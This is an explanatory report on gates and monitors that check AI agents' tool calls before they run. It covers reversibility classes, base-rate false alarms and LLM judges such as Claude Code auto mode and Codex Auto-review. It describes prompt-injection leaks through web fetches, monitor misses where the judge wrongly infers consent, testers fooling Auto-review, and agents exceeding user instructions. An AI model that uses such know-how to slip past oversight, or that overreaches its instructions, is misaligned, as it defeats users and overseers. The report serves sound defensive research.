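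There may be signs of trouble before a harmful call. The agent has to open the file containing the account details before it can email them, and a monitor might notice that. But opening the file could also be a normal part of preparing invoices, in which case the email is the first clear evidence.

The version the gate checks must also be the version the agent sends. Suppose the gate approves an email with the new price list attached, and another program replaces the attachment before the email leaves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a check "goes stale" unless it is tied to the version of the file it examined. A vehicle can keep extra metres of distance to allow for an old sensor reading, but there is no equivalent margin for an email whose attachment has changed.

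### When harmful calls are rare

False alarms are a bigger problem when harmful calls are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 calls, 10 of them harmful. The gate misses 10% of the harmful calls and wrongly stops 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Gate stops the call | Gate lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful calls | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 harmless calls | about 200 | about 9,790 |

One harmful call runs, and a person who has to review every stopped call will see about 22 harmless calls for every harmful one. These rates are illustrations too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that engineers need to measure a learned check's errors on the kind of work it will supervise.

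*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which studies predictions of violence, compares this problem to medical screening, where even a good test produces many false alarms if the disease is rare. The gate stops 90% of harmful calls and 2% of harmless ones, so a harmful call is 45 times as likely to be stopped as a harmless one. But there are 999 harmless calls for every harmful one, so the odds that a stopped call is harmful are 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22. For half of the stopped calls to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%.

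Real detectors can do worse than this example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that if attackers hijacked one run in a thousand, only 0.4% of one detector's alerts would be correct.

The gate can avoid many false alarms by not inspecting safe calls, much as a vehicle's monitor doesn't intervene when d(x) is larger than M. The system in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) lets a cheap model carry out searches and lookups without supervision, and brings in a stronger model only when an action would change something. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 calls are lookups, and all 10 harmful calls are among the other 2,000. If the gate inspects only those 2,000, it wrongly stops about 40 calls instead of 200, but still misses one harmful call.

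*CASEL* (2026) gives the example of a search and an irreversible transfer that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. A gate that considers only uncertainty treats them the same, although the agent can repeat the search. A gate that inspects every change would distinguish the two, but it would still treat an easily reversed edit like an irreversible commitment.

This works only if the gate sorts the calls correctly. A web search sends the search terms to another company's server, even though it looks like a lookup. If an agent searches for a customer's name and account number, it has disclosed them. A gate that skips every call labelled "search" would not inspect that call.

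### Vehicle monitors check commands in advance too

Runtime assurance also filters commands before they reach the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues place the safety mechanism between the primary controller and the vehicle, where it receives the current state and the requested command. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a vehicle that calculates where the actual command could take it in every control period.

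Checking first is therefore not what separates a gate from a vehicle's monitor. The important difference is in what each check must know.

A vehicle's monitor needs the current state, the command, and equations that predict the command's effect. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, show how such a prediction works for a small local power network whose voltage a neural network controls. They estimate the value of h one control period ahead by

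ĥ = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + …

where η is the control period, h′ is the rate at which h changes under the proposed command, and h″ is the rate at which h′ changes. They stop after a fixed number of terms and subtract the largest error that the missing terms could cause. If the result is zero or less, the backup takes over. The backup also takes over if the system is so near its operating limits that the command could push it past them, because the error bound would then no longer apply.

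For the car two units from the wall at speed 1, h is 3. Full throttle for 0.1 time units changes h by −0.4 from the first rate and −0.02 from the second, leaving 2.58. This is exact because the later terms are all zero. For more complicated systems, the error bound provides a safety allowance, like the extra metres in a stopping distance.

The monitor only needs to predict one control period ahead because h already accounts for what the backup can do afterwards. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes other switching rules that look only one period ahead.

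No backup can take over after an email has disclosed the account details, so the gate has to predict the consequences before the email is sent. The prediction depends on who will receive the email, whether they are entitled to the information, and what harm they could do with it. Engineers have no equation for these consequences, so they have no bound on the prediction's error.

The gate has to distinguish harmful emails from harmless ones, and knowing that an email can't be unsent isn't enough to do this, because that is true of both kinds. A rule that blocked every irreversible action would also block the announcement of the new prices, which is harmless and which the firm has no reason to want to unsend.

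The effects of some tool calls are much easier to predict. If an agent asks to delete a file, a gate can check the path and whether a backup exists, then predict the result almost as reliably as a monitor can predict a car's position. Baheri and Wei note that a file system responds to a deletion the same way whichever model requests it. One filter can therefore supervise different models, just as Auto GCAS can supervise different pilots.

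### Sudden physical actions and gradual digital ones

The difference also doesn't depend on whether a system is physical or digital. If an F-16 pilot releases a bomb, Auto GCAS can still save the aircraft, but it can't recall the bomb. No altitude provides a margin against releasing it over the wrong place. A check would have to happen before the release and consider the target, which is much closer to judging whether an email should be sent than to judging whether an aircraft can still pull out of a dive.

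Less dramatic physical actions can also end the chance of recovery. In *HarnessPAI* (2026), a simulated two-armed robot picks up the wrong object and cannot recover to finish its task. The paper recommends checking for errors before high-risk actions because a robot can't reset the physical world as it might reset a program. *Physical AI* (2026) also recommends predicting risks whose consequences could develop faster than anyone could correct them.

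Many software effects build up slowly enough for the vehicle method to work. Suppose an agent runs up a cloud-computing bill of at most £2 a minute, and the firm can afford to lose £100. A monitor that checks every minute can measure the margin in pounds. It starts with d = 100 and M = 2, so it doesn't need to inspect the agent's individual requests for computing time until the £100 is nearly spent. The backup is to stop the computers, which works if they stop promptly and no other charges are pending.

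Software can also undo some effects completely, as with the price list. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of the system's state before any destructive action, but acknowledges that this doesn't cover effects outside the system. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes, restoring a local file does not retract a published release.

Whether a call can be undone sometimes depends on more than its type. For example, a deleted file can be recovered unless it was the last copy.

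## Which agent actions can be undone, and can that be known in advance?

If every tool call could be sorted in advance by how hard it is to undo, a gate could focus on the hardest ones. Two papers from 2026 define classes for this purpose, and one also tests whether the promised undo works.

### Reversibility is not severity

How hard an action is to reverse does not determine how much harm it does. The price announcement is irreversible but harmless, while a double payment can leave the firm unable to pay its staff even if the supplier later returns the money.

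Some schemes combine an action's reversibility and its potential harm in one scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agent actions into twelve classes "graded by reversibility and consequence". Reading is A1, drafting an email for a person is A3 and moving funds is A9. The top class, A12, is for creating other agents, and the paper describes it as "amplifying", which is unrelated to whether the action can be undone. A single list is convenient for a bank writing permissions, but a high position on it could mean that an action is hard to reverse, that it could do great harm, or both, and these need different safeguards. For example, saving a copy first helps with a harmful edit to a file but not with a harmful email.

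### Three requirements for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, treat reversibility as a separate question from severity. They set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The actor already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
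- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the agent enters a price of £1.50 instead of £15. If the price list is in a private folder alongside yesterday's version, and the agent is allowed to edit both, all three requirements for undoing the change are met. If a log records the old price but only the owner can change the list, the agent can look up the old price but can't restore it. If the list is on the firm's website and a customer has ordered at £1.50, correcting the file doesn't settle what the firm owes the customer.

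Waghmare and Sufi build five classes on these requirements. The examples below apply their definitions to the small firm.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading the price list | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Editing the private price list after saving a copy | Act, then notify somebody |
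| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Scheduling a payment that the bank will cancel for a fixed £10 fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Paying a bill twice, so that the supplier has to agree to return the money | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Emailing a customer's account details to a stranger | Never act without a person's authorisation |

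A call with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and a call that the software doesn't recognise gets R4. Each tool has a base class for the broadest thing it can do, and rules can lower that class for narrower requests. Such a rule has to describe a safe request exactly. For example, a database query that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data, so a rule can't assign R0 based on that word alone.

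A firm can also lower a call to R1 by saving the earlier state first. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs; otherwise the call keeps its original class. The firm has to make the copy and check that it is complete, because the classifier does neither. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

R3 still partly reflects severity, because it includes any change to access rights, passwords or the availability of a service, even one that a single click would reverse. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this mixture, and also a difficulty with notifications. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is R4, but if a change merely triggers a notification, only the change determines the class. If the firm keeps its price list in a shared document that emails every edit to the customers who follow it, the wrong price could count as restorable even after those customers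 have read it.

### An algebraic definition

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) also classify actions, but to determine what an agent can still do when its user changes the instructions halfway through a task. They argue that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility", because a better planner can't recall an email or a settled payment.

They define a reversible action a as one with an inverse a⁻¹ such that

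a⁻¹ ∘ a = id

meaning that doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some later action leads to a state that is acceptable under the new instructions. An irreversible action has neither, or its compensation costs too much. The remaining class, which they call idempotent, is for actions that don't change the world, such as reading a file.

Their examples make clear that they use "idempotent" to mean read-only, which is the wrong word. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and this is also the formula they give. Setting a price to £15 and deleting a file both satisfy it, although both change the world.

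The two papers disagree about how to classify sent email. Zhai and colleagues list it as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Each classification fits some emails, since a correction is an adequate remedy for a wrong price but not for leaked account details, so a scheme with only one class for "send email" will misclassify some of them.

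The algebraic definition also leaves out who may perform the inverse and who has already seen the change. A broader definition could include both by counting permissions and people's knowledge as part of the state of the world, but very few actions that outsiders can observe would then have an inverse.

Zhai and colleagues summarise a task by its reversibility ratio

ρ = (number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible) / (number of available tools)

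An agent that can read files, edit files, send emails and pay invoices has a ratio ρ of 0.5. The paper then claims that among n actions, the expected number with unavoidable costs is at least (1 − ρ)n. This doesn't follow, because ρ depends on which tools an agent has, not on how often it uses them. If the agent makes 98 reads and edits, sends one email and pays one invoice, the formula predicts at least 50 costly actions, but there are at most two.

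One of the paper's own test runs, with a ratio of 0.25, shows the same problem. The agent had taken nine steps to plan an event when the user switched from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The formula predicts that at least 6.75 steps would cause trouble. Only one did, a proposal the agent had already sent, and even a sent proposal causes trouble only if the new instructions contradict it.

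The same experiment, with 1,008 runs on the DeepSeek-V3 model, compared ways of responding to such a change. Going back only to the earliest conflicting action discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, while starting again discarded 11.41. A language model scored the results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5 respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, the researchers simulated the tools and assigned every class in advance, so the experiment shows how to use the classes once they are known but gives little evidence about whether they can be known.

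### What the labels for 536 tools show

Waghmare and Sufi assigned classes to real tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to software. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more of these tools. Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers, with 333 rated R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Irreversible tools (R4) are therefore about a fifth of the total and more than half of the 203 tools rated above R0. All of these labels are drafts, which the researchers wrote and audited with help from AI.

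Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels with the tools' own annotations. MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", which means it deals with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi counted read-only tools as R0 and any other open-world tools as R4. Of the remaining tools, they counted the destructive ones as R3 and the others as R1.

Comparable annotations existed for 481 tools. The translation matched the registry's class for 363 of them, gave a higher class for 85 and gave a lower one for 33. Most of the agreement came from tools that only read. The two agreed on 92% of the 303 tools the registry rates R0 and on 47% of the other 178. Some of the disagreement was inevitable because the translation never produces R2.

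If a firm required approval for R2 and above, switching from the registry to the annotations would change whether 61 tools need approval. Of these, 20 would no longer need it and 41 would start to. Ten tools are rated irreversible in the registry but annotated as read-only.

The MCP specification warns against trusting annotations from an untrusted source. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that write their own tools, rates each tool by the least reversible kind of effect it has permission to cause. A developer can declare a tool harder to undo than this rating but not easier, and the runtime refuses to start if any declaration breaks that rule. Somebody still has to classify the effects correctly.

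Sufi, who co-wrote the registry paper, also reviewed 150 of the tools. He rated 148 and declined to rate two for lack of evidence. His rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for six. He gave the first nine ratings one at a time, with explanations. The other 139 were an AI system's suggestions, which he approved in batches. At least one was wrong, because it placed a browser's search tool in R0 even though the tool has an option to write its results to a file.

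The overall match rate was 51%, but the review agreed with the registry on 58 of the 68 rated tools in the extreme classes, R0 and R4, and on only 17 of the 80 in the middle three. Of the 31 tools that the registry rates as restorable, Sufi left one there and moved the other 30 to higher classes. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so contested cases were overrepresented. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the match rate to about 74%.

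The 51%, the 74% and the 75% agreement with the annotations all come from comparing one judgement with another, so none of them measures accuracy. To measure accuracy, somebody would have to compare the labels with what the tools actually do. The reviewer also helped write the paper and mostly approved suggestions, so his agreement isn't independent evidence. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows them.

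### Trying to undo the actions

Checking whether a label is true requires running the tool and trying to undo its effects. Waghmare and Sufi did this for a few tools. They picked cases that might expose a problem, so their results show how an undo can fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

In the file experiment, the software saved a copy of a private file before the agent edited it, and in some cases a colleague then edited the file too. The researchers compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file with different characters and line endings. The first restored the whole saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's change from the colleague's.

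| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased, 4 of 4 | No undo, colleague's work kept, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept, 4 of 4 |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased, 4 of 4 | No undo, colleague's work kept, 4 of 4 | No undo, colleague's work kept, 4 of 4 |

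In 12 further cases the software couldn't save a copy, and it withheld the agent's edit every time. That makes 48 cases in all.

Let s be the original file, a the agent's edit and b the colleague's. The file is now b(a(s)), and the firm wants b(s), which is the colleague's edit without the agent's. Restoring the saved copy gives s, which always erases the colleague's edit. Applying the inverse of a gives a⁻¹(b(a(s))), which equals b(s) if the order of the two edits makes no difference. That is true of edits to separate paragraphs and generally false of edits to the same line. The definition a⁻¹ ∘ a = id guarantees a clean undo only if nothing else changes the file between the edit and the undo.

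A second experiment used six MCP tools for Git, which records successive versions of files as a chain of commits, and SQLite, a small database. It covered 16 scenarios with two sample texts each, making 32 cases. The researchers reran all 32 from a fresh start and got the same results.

The registry rates Git's commit tool R1 because a command called a soft reset moves the chain back by one commit without changing the files. This worked both times in the ordinary scenario but failed both times when the commit had completed a merge, which joins two lines of work. In the merge cases, the reset restored the files but not the markers that record a merge in progress, so committing again would create an ordinary commit with no link to the second line of work.

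When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the same undo removed the colleague's commit from the chain and left the agent's in place. The colleague's work was recoverable because the file was still on disk. A check prevented this error by leaving the undo to a person if the agent's commit was no longer the latest.

In SQLite, the agent created a table and the undo deleted it. This restored the database when the table was ordinary, but left an empty internal table behind when the table numbered its rows automatically. A small residue like this justifies R2 instead of R1. When a colleague had added a row to the new table, the undo also erased that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a test that compared only the states before and after would have recorded a perfect recovery.

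Labels can also overstate how hard an action is to undo. The registry rates SQLite's tool for changing data R4 because each change is permanent by the time the tool reports back. But when the researchers had saved the old value, a reverse update restored it in both cases. It also worked both times a colleague had changed a different row. When the colleague had changed the same row, the reverse update did nothing and the colleague's value survived.

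The last experiment tested whether half-written text could be recovered after an agent closed its browser tab. Waghmare and Sufi ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, then repeated them all. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A rich-text editor holding an unsaved draft came back empty in all three browsers. If the page had saved a local copy at every change, the whole draft returned in all three. The researchers operated Safari differently from the other two, so the browser may not explain Safari's different result.

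These results show that a tool's name isn't enough to determine its class. The same "close tab" action destroyed one draft but not another, depending on how the page stored its text. A commit was restorable unless it completed a merge. A gate such as *POLAR* could check facts like these when the call arrives, but not whether a colleague will edit the file ten minutes later. At most, we can know in advance that an action is reversible under certain conditions, for example that an edit can be undone if the saved copy survives and nobody else changes the same lines first.

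A tool's name is least informative when the tool runs code. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents under attack in simulated workplaces, counted 8,700 direct tool calls by Google's Gemini 3.8 model in 180 runs, and 87.6% of them executed code. The share may be different in ordinary work, since these were attack tests. The agents used code to search files and inspect spreadsheets, but a few lines of Python can also delete those files. To check such a call, a gate has to work out what the program will do, which is much harder than checking the path of one file.

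### When reading gives information away

Both classification schemes put reading in their lowest class, and Zhai and colleagues explicitly include fetching a web page. But fetching a page sends its address to a server, and the address can contain other information, as a search query can.

Suppose a fraudulent invoice contains hidden instructions to check a delivery at a web address that ends with the customer's account number. The agent fetches the page, which changes nothing on the site but records the number in the fraudster's server log, where the firm can't delete it. Although the request is a read, it doesn't meet the requirement that no outsider has received anything.

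Whether a fetch is reversible therefore depends on what the agent has read beforehand. In Waghmare and Sufi's software, once the agent has read data, any call that could send information outside becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. Fetching a supplier's catalogue could be R0 at the start of a session and R4 after the agent has opened a customer's file. In their replay of recorded runs, this rule caught more attacks than a simple distinction between reading and writing, and every extra attack it caught depended on treating web reading as a possible leak. However, the rule doesn't distinguish between a customer's file and a price list that anyone can see.

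Reading data can also disclose it to the person who asked for it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a group of tool calls in which agents retrieved patients' medical records and displayed them to users. If an agent shows a record to the wrong person, the disclosure can't be undone, even though the database hasn't changed.

### How often agents take irreversible actions

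The same study estimates how common irreversible actions are in real use. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API. Its model Claude classified each call using the instructions and the conversation so far. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) "appear to be irreversible", such as sending an email to a customer.

This is consistent with the registry, in which 21.5% of tools are irreversible, because the registry counts tools while Anthropic counts calls. An agent may have one tool for sending email and four for reading files, and call the file-reading tools hundreds of times before it sends anything.

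The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher than 0.8%. If an agent made 100 calls in each task and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of such tasks would include at least one irreversible call. Real calls aren't independent, and irreversible ones probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that figure. Anthropic couldn't measure the actual share directly because it has no reliable way to link separate calls into one session.

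Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample, and Anthropic notes that long jobs with repeated file edits are overrepresented. An agent that answers customers' emails could have a far higher share of irreversible actions. Anthropic also couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, such as trades that nobody executed, and its data covers only its own customers.

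The share of calls marked irreversible is so small that even a low rate of classification errors could distort it. If Claude had wrongly marked 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible and caught every irreversible one, about 62% of the calls it marked would be errors. Missed irreversible calls would make the estimate too low. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the calls, so they validated the classifications against internal data where they could. The share also depends on the definition of "irreversible". Zhai and colleagues would call the email to a customer compensable instead.

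Anthropic reports that 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. This figure covers all calls, so it doesn't show whether people were checking the irreversible ones. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true figure is probably lower.

The tools people give to agents have been changing quickly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked 177,436 public MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute, with data only to early 2026. Tools that act on outside systems, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

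Downloads are an indirect measure of use, since a developer who installs a server once might use it once or every day. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, and he counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. His "action" category is also much wider than irreversible actions, since it includes editing a file. Stein didn't measure reversibility, but he suggests that future monitoring should distinguish actions by how reversible they are.

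## How do gates judge an action before it runs, and how well do they do it?

Gates differ in how much information they need about a call. Simple gates are fast and predictable, but they can check only what a call touches or whether it can be undone, not whether anybody wanted it. To check that, a firm needs a language model or a person, and both are less predictable than a rule.

### Fixed rules on tools and arguments

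The small firm could let its agent read any file, edit files in one folder, and send email only to addresses on the customer list. Ordinary software can check each call against these rules, and it always gives the same answer for the same call.

Coding agents use fixed rules to settle most calls before a slower check begins. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs tools without further checks if they can't change anything, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It also allows edits inside the project's own folder, because a developer can review and reverse them later. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands in a sandbox, which limits the files a program can change and the networks it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside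 OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. OpenAI lets its own copies of Codex contact expected websites, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A rule that allows a tool allows everything the tool can do. Developers who tire of permission requests often allow every command that starts with "python", which looks specific but covers anything a Python program can do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands by June 2026. By its count, 5% had allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed general-purpose programs such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit in a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff. One settings file permanently allowed Codex to start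 another copy of itself with its restrictions turned off.

Even a narrow rule can't check whether a permitted call is right. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, separates four checks for software that publishes students' grades. The request must be complete, the students must exist, the agent must have permission to publish grades, and a person must have accepted these exact grades. Fixed rules can handle the first three. If somebody has already added a fraudster to the small firm's supplier list, his £400 invoice would pass such rules because it is complete, names a listed supplier and is under the £500 limit.

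### Reversibility classes and the replay of 2,158 runs

With the classes R0 to R4, a fixed rule also depends on whether somebody could undo the call. Waghmare and Sufi tested what this adds by replaying 2,158 recorded runs and working out whether a gate would have paused each call for approval. The agents weren't rerun, so the replay doesn't show what they would have done after a pause.

The runs came from two public tests. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. The runs included 1,209 harmless ones and 949 with an injected attack. The attack reached its goal in 47 of those 949 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to a particular call in 29 of the 47.

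| Gate | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every call that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web reads treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard, which covers calls that could leak what the agent has already read, caught 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and made nine more approval requests. All 11 extra catches depend on treating web reads as possible disclosures, as the last row of the table shows. The result therefore supports dropping the assumption that fetching a web page is harmless. It doesn't show that the five classes catch more attacks than a simple read/write rule.

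The perfect score also rests on only 29 cases. They aren't a random sample, because the researchers left out the 18 successful attacks they couldn't link to a call. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. Every run also came from one 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The nine extra requests seem few partly because the read/write rule already triggers so many. The session guard would have paused about 22% of the calls in the harmless runs, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a request. Saving copies of files first, so that edits could be reversed, removed one request from the harmless runs. Pausing an attack also stops it only if somebody refuses the request.

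### How POLAR searches for a way back

A class describes how recoverable an action is in general. *POLAR* (October 2026) instead looks for the particular calls that would undo a given action. Its first component is an action ontology, a list of how each tool's effects relate to other tools. A curator writes the list by hand, choosing among five relations.

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
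| Exact inverse | Another tool restores the old value | w |
| Bounded reversal | The tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool partly makes up for the effect, at a cost | w × (1 − loss) |
| Irreversible consumption | The call uses up something nobody can replace | 0 |
| External side effect | The call reaches somebody or something outside | 0 |

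The weight w, which is above 0 and at most 1, records the curator's confidence in the entry. The loss represents a cost such as a cancellation fee. A language model can draft entries for a new tool, but the gate doesn't use them until a curator approves them.

The second component, a projection of the current state, lists facts such as how many bags a reservation includes. The software rebuilds this list at every turn from the database and the calls already executed, without using the agent's account of what has happened.

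The search then works backwards from the most recent call. For each call it looks up a possible undo, checks any condition against the current state, and joins the undos into an inverse sequence. The sequence's score is that of its weakest step:

score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

If no complete sequence exists, or the score is below 0.80, the gate blocks the call and gives the agent a fixed refusal.

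Suppose an airline's agent wants to add a bag to a reservation and then change the flight. Adding the bag is a bounded reversal with weight 0.99, because the same tool can remove the bag while the reservation is still open. Changing the flight is compensable, because the agent can change it back but the passenger loses some money. With a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1, this step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. The inverse sequence restores the old flight and then removes the bag, and it takes the lower of the two steps' scores, 0.81. This is just above the threshold, so the gate allows both actions.

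If the curator had set the loss at 0.12 instead of 0.1, the flight change would score 0.792 and the gate would block it. If the sequence also included emailing the passenger a voucher, that step and the whole sequence would score 0.

Under the weakest-step rule, many reversible calls can't offset one irreversible call. But the rule doesn't account for costs that build up. Ten flight changes that score 0.81 each still score 0.81 together, although the passenger pays ten times. The software adds up the losses along each path only to choose between paths that have already passed the threshold.

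The threshold matters most for the airline tasks. In one set of logged decisions, every candidate pool for an airline call contained a path scoring at least 0.50, but only 36.6% contained one scoring at least 0.80, and only 17.6% contained one scoring at least 0.85. In a separate test, varying the losses around the chosen values changed one model's average reward by at most 0.053. The exact losses therefore mattered little to that model's results, but the test doesn't show whether the curator's entries were correct.

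The tested version of the search also checks a bounded reversal's condition before the action, but the condition needs to hold afterwards, when somebody might want to undo the action. If the firm could cancel an order only while its account held at least £50, and the order itself took the balance below £50, the check would pass but the cancellation would fail. *POLAR* describes the inverse sequence as a hypothesis and never runs it. A forgotten entry is just as serious. If a curator records that an agent can restore an old price but forgets that every price change emails the firm's customers, the gate will approve the change because the price can be restored.

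### What POLAR's results measure

The researchers tested the gate on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks with six models. Each combination of model and domain, or cell, had 150 attempted runs with the gate and 150 without. The table gives the change in average reward, rounded to two decimal places. Reward is a score between 0 and 1 for completing the task.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
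|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

With the gate, average reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four models improved on airline tasks, but the two that did best there without the gate scored lower with it. Five of the six models did worse on retail tasks. Runs that ended in technical errors complicate the comparison. When the researchers compared only tasks that finished both with and without the gate, the 95% interval for the change in reward was entirely above zero in four combinations and entirely below zero in another four.

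Reward doesn't measure harm prevented, and one experiment suggests that the airline gains may have little to do with searching for an inverse. When the researchers restricted the gate to exact inverses, which no airline tool has, it blocked nearly every change. Reward for Qwen3 8B still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments. A likely explanation is that weak agents often make wrong changes, and blocking most changes prevents some of those mistakes.

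The list of blocked calls helps explain the retail losses. The gate blocked calls 1,745 times, including 910 for lack of an acceptable inverse and 833 for an external side effect. In retail, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations. As with the price announcement, these were actions somebody had asked for, and a customer returning a pair of shoes doesn't want a way to undo the return. No one labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the gate's missed detections and false alarms are unknown.

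The researchers compared *POLAR* with their adaptation of an earlier system, in which a language model reads the conversation and criticises each call. This critic did worse than *POLAR* on airline tasks with all six models, but better on retail tasks with five of them. It may have done better on retail because it could read what the customer had requested. The researchers hadn't confirmed that their adaptation worked as well as the original system.

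### Language models as judges

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model decides whether to block tool calls that the fixed rules don't settle. According to Anthropic, this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so they can't influence the decision, and the tool results so a malicious web page can't reach the model.

This also removes some useful evidence. If the agent cancels job 123, the judge can't check whether the agent found that number in a list or invented it. But in Anthropic's tests, the judge performed worse when it received everything. When it received only the tool calls, it missed less but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

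The judge works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the tool call, it considers the same information again and reasons at length. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, and misses on two sets of dangerous actions: 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

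With the first stage alone, the judge wrongly stopped 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, from about 850 false alarms to 40, but it also released some dangerous calls that the first stage had caught. The miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on the real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on the synthetic leaks. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

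In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and Claude might then overwrite the shared record of earlier versions. The judge would take the vague request as permission for the destructive command. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

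OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, judges requests by Codex to act outside its sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot, Auto-review refused seven of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer method after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% may not be false alarms, since the users may have been wrong to approve them.

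Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic actions that went beyond the user's instructions. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that run malicious code, steal secrets or upload files. That rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. The researchers also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

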